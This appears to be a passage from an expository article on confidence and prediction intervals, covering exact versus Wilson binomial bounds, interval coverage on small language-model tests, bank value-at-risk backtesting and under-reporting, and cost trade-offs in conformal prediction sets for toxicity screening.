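In psychological experiments, Yaniv and Foster found that people often prefer a narrow interval that misses the true value to a wider one that contains it. That can be reasonable when the narrow interval only just misses, as on approach 7. But someone who has to act before learning the true value can't tell whether the case is like approach 7 or approach 9.

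### Exact or approximate bounds

The upper bounds on the miss rate used above come from exact binomial probabilities. Clopper and Pearson introduced the two-sided version in 1934. Their 95% interval excludes a miss rate only if, at that rate, the chance of at least as many misses as observed, or the chance of at most as many, is below 2.5%. Its coverage is never below 95%.

Its coverage is usually well above 95%, and statisticians disagree about whether this is a fault. Agresti and Coull argued in 1998 that approximate intervals are better than "exact" ones. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, cite them in calling the Clopper–Pearson interval overly conservative in practice. They recommend an approximate interval that Wilson published in 1927, or a Bayesian one. For k misses in n cases, Wilson's 95% interval contains every miss rate p for which

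|k − np| ≤ 1.96·√(np(1 − p)).

The more common normal approximation uses the observed rate k/n instead of p to calculate the standard deviation. If there are no misses, the standard deviation is zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point at zero.

With 20 test cases, we can list every possible number of misses and calculate the exact coverage. Suppose the real miss rate is 10%. Wilson's interval contains it when there are 0 to 4 misses, which happens 95.7% of the time. The Clopper–Pearson interval also contains it when there are 5, which raises coverage to 98.9%. The common normal approximation contains it only when there are 1 to 6 misses. Its coverage is 87.6% because it fails whenever there are no misses.

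| Real miss rate | Common approximation | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 14.8% | 85.2% | 98.9% |
| 5% | 63.9% | 92.5% | 98.4% |
| 10% | 87.6% | 95.7% | 98.9% |
| 30% | 94.7% | 97.5% | 97.5% |

Because the number of misses is a whole number, no interval of this kind can have exactly 95% coverage at every miss rate. The Clopper–Pearson interval's coverage never falls below 95%, while the Wilson interval's is above 95% at some miss rates and below it at others. The Clopper–Pearson guarantee requires a moderately wider interval. For two misses in 20 cases, the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 1.2% to 31.7% and the Wilson interval from 2.8% to 30.1%, so the Clopper–Pearson interval is about 12% wider.

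The failures behind Wilson's 85.2% are mostly harmless when testing a method that rarely misses. They occur when a single miss in 20 cases gives an interval that starts at 0.9%, just above the real rate of 0.8%, so the method looks slightly worse than it is. A safety engineer cares more about the upper end. Wilson's formula for a one-sided 95% bound requires only 2,703 cases without a miss to claim 99.9% coverage, instead of 2,995. A method with a real miss rate of 0.1% would then pass 6.7% of the time instead of 5%.

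Choosing between the exact bound and Wilson's interval matters much less than avoiding the common approximation. If a regulator has set a 5% limit on the chance of approving a bad method, the exact bound is the right choice because it keeps to that limit. When no such limit applies, Wilson's interval better describes how a method performed.

### Language-model tests with few questions

The same intervals apply to a language model's accuracy, since each answer is either right or wrong. Bowyer and colleagues point out that many tests of advanced models are small because good questions are expensive. Their examples include a set of 15 competition math problems and a set of 75 machine-learning contests. Larger tests often consist of small parts that need separate intervals.

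If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, the common normal approximation gives an interval of zero width at 100%. Wilson's 95% interval runs from 83.9% to 100%, and the Clopper–Pearson interval from 83.2% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues found both zero-width intervals and intervals extending beyond 100% in results from a real 20-question test of tool use.

One study measured coverage by simulating models whose true accuracy was known. It drew 100 accuracies evenly between 0 and 1, and for each generated 200 tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. With 100 questions, the common 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed answers, also fell short. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the nominal level at every size.

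The 92.5% is an average over all accuracies, and coverage is much lower for very accurate models. A model whose real accuracy is 99% answers all 100 questions correctly 37% of the time, and the common interval then shrinks to the single point 100%, which misses the real accuracy. Coverage at that accuracy is therefore only about 63%.

The averaging also favours the Bayesian method. Its prior treats all accuracies as equally likely, and the simulation drew them that way, so correct average coverage was guaranteed. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions and report that Bayesian coverage generally stayed at or above that of the common approximation, especially on small tests. These results support their advice to avoid the approximation, but are weaker evidence that Bayesian intervals have the right coverage for a particular model.

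Coverage falls further when questions are related. Suppose a test has 20 passages with five questions each, and the results on questions about the same passage have a correlation of 0.5. The 100 questions then provide only as much information as 33 independent ones, and a nominal 95% interval that ignores the correlation has about 74% coverage. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the usual correction for clusters didn't reach the nominal level on small tests. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters reached it at every test size.

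When two models answer the same questions, comparing their answers question by question usually gives a narrower interval for the gap in accuracy than treating the two sets of answers as independent, because hard questions tend to be hard for both. The same approach works for comparing the miss rates of two interval methods on the same cases. Only cases where exactly one method misses provide evidence about which misses more often.

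### How banks set their own margins

Banks that trade securities make a daily forecast called value at risk. At the 99% level, this is a loss the bank should exceed on only one trading day in 100, so it is one end of an interval. Regulators call each larger loss an exception. They also set the bank's required capital as a multiple of its value at risk, so a bank with wider intervals must hold more capital.

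Regulators raise the multiple after too many exceptions to discourage low forecasts. *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes the American rules, which set the multiple at 3.00 for up to four exceptions in 250 days, 3.40 for five and 4.00 for ten or more. The newer international rules from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) raise it from 1.50 to 2.00, the same proportion.

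Counting misses over 250 days can't separate good forecasts from bad ones very well. According to BIS, a model with true 99% coverage has a 10.8% chance of five or more misses. A model with a real coverage of 98% misses twice as often as it should, yet it has four or fewer misses about 44% of the time.

Banks have little reason to pad their forecasts to avoid the higher multiple. Averaged over all possible counts, the higher multiple raises an accurate bank's capital requirement by only about 1.7%. When capital was simply the multiple times value at risk, padding the forecast by 10% raised the requirement by 10%. A bank that cared only about capital would therefore have avoided large margins.

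Canadian banks nevertheless padded their risk forecasts heavily. *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?* (Perignon, Deng and Wang, 2008) examined 7,354 trading days at Canada's six largest banks and found two exceptions, when 74 would be expected. It estimated that the banks overstated their risk by 19% to 79%. If daily results were Gaussian, two exceptions would correspond to forecasts about 49% too large.

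Perignon and colleagues attribute the padding partly to extreme caution and partly to the way banks added up the risks of different business lines, which allowed too little for risks that offset one another. The test itself may also explain part of the gap. In *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, O'Brien and Szerszen (2014) explain that the American banks they studied included fees and interest in their daily results but forecast only changes in the value of their holdings. The extra income made exceptions rarer.

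Heavy padding in calm years didn't protect banks in the financial crisis. O'Brien and Szerszen studied five large American banks from the early 2000s through the crisis. Over the whole period, the exception rates of all but one were statistically consistent with 1%, but almost all the exceptions came during the crisis, when every bank's rate was well above 1%. Before the crisis, the average forecast was roughly twice as large as needed. A forecast based on recent swings in each bank's own results was more accurate in both periods because it adjusted faster.

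Most of these forecasts would have passed a test that only counted exceptions overall, so a test of coverage over time also has to check whether exceptions cluster. In a good forecast, an exception is no more likely the day after another exception than on any other day. But *Evaluating Banks' Value-at-Risk Models during the COVID-19 Crisis*, a 2023 book chapter, reports that exceptions in the previous ten business days helped to predict new ones.

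Some of the crisis exceptions may have been deliberate. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses 497 quarterly reports from large banks in the United States, Europe and Canada. An accurate 99% forecast would give 0.63 exceptions a quarter on average.

| Period | Exceptions per bank per quarter |
|---|---|
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 |
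| All years | 0.54 |

A fall of one standard deviation in a bank's equity capital led to 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, after allowing for differences between banks and for market-wide shocks. Begley and colleagues argue that banks short of capital understated their risk to reduce the capital they had to hold immediately, even though they might be penalized later.

Their best evidence against the simpler explanation, that weak banks had worse models, comes from the threshold at five exceptions. A bank that crosses it faces closer supervision and other compliance costs, so it has less to lose from further exceptions. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as banks just below it. A bank's model probably doesn't suddenly get worse at that point, although its recent exceptions could still indicate a persistent fault.

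The pattern returned in the first quarter of 2020, when nine of the largest American banks averaged 6.3 exceptions, ten times the expected number. Abboud and colleagues blame the markets more than the models, since the best of their simple benchmark forecasts had six exceptions on a mixed portfolio. This is a fair defence of the banks' modelling, but the banks' forecasts still missed far more often than their confidence level implied. Regulators excluded the exceptions from 6 to 27 March, which would otherwise have raised capital requirements by $3.3 billion when banks were already under strain.

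Risk.net's *Market knee-jerks keep VAR models on their toes* reports that about three dozen American banks together never had more than seven exceptions a quarter between the second quarter of 2020 and the third quarter of 2021. The total then ranged from 10 to 30 until early 2023, and reached 15 in the last quarter of 2024. With accurate 99% forecasts, 36 banks would have about 23 exceptions in an ordinary quarter, so seven is too few and 15 is still below the expected number. The article treats the higher totals as a sign of trouble, but people used to padded forecasts can easily mistake normal coverage for failure.

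### Equal coverage and different use

Two sets of predictions can have nearly the same coverage and still differ greatly in how useful they are. Zwart gives detailed audit results for two of the toxicity tests, SR-MMP and NR-AR. Both used the same type of model and the same coverage target. For every 1,000 compounds, the results were:

| Result | SR-MMP | NR-AR |
|---|---|---|
| One label, correct | 687 | 101 |
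| One label, wrong | 81 | 61 |
| Both labels | 232 | 838 |
| Coverage | 91.9% | 93.9% |

On NR-AR, most sets contained both labels, which is always correct but doesn't help a chemist decide anything. These sets kept overall coverage at 94% even though single-label sets were wrong 38% of the time, compared with 11% on SR-MMP. When the only label was "active", it was wrong about two thirds of the time. A chemist who took the coverage as the reliability of a single label would be badly misled.

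These are different data sets, and active compounds are much rarer in NR-AR. But two rules can also differ this way on the same data. Suppose a laboratory compares two rules on 1,000 compounds. It runs further tests on a compound if the prediction set contains both labels and otherwise trusts the single label.

| Result | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct single label | 600 | 750 |
| Toxic compound labelled safe | 20 | 80 |
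| Safe compound labelled toxic | 80 | 20 |
| Both labels | 300 | 150 |

Both rules have 90% coverage. Suppose a further test costs 5, wrongly rejecting a safe compound costs 20, and accepting a toxic one costs 100. Rule A then costs 5,100 in total and Rule B 9,150. If accepting a toxic compound costs only 20, perhaps because a later stage will catch it, Rule A costs 3,500 and Rule B 2,750. The better rule therefore depends on costs that the coverage figure doesn't include.

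The costs also determine whether the laboratory should test compounds whose sets contain both labels. With a cost of 100 for accepting a toxic compound, further tests have the lowest expected cost only if between 5% and 75% of these compounds are toxic. Accepting them all is better below 5%, and rejecting them all is better above 75%. The prediction set alone doesn't reveal this percentage. Zwart mentions work by Hullman and colleagues that calls prediction sets a "murky" interface for this kind of reason, and proposes publishing a table of how often each set occurs with each true label. The audit cases used to test coverage can also supply this table, so users can apply their own costs without recalibrating the model.
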